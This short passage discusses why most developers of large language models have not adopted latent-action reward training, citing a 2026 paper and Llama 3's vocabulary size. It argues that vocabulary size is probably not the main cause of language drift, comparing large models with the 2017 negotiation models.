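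Most developers of large models have not adopted the method. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), reward training still usually lets the model choose from its full vocabulary, which has 128,000 tokens in Llama 3, and researchers have tested latent actions only in models of moderate size. Despite their larger vocabularies, large models generally do not write much worse after reward training than the small negotiation models of 2017 did, which suggests that vocabulary size is not the main cause of drift.
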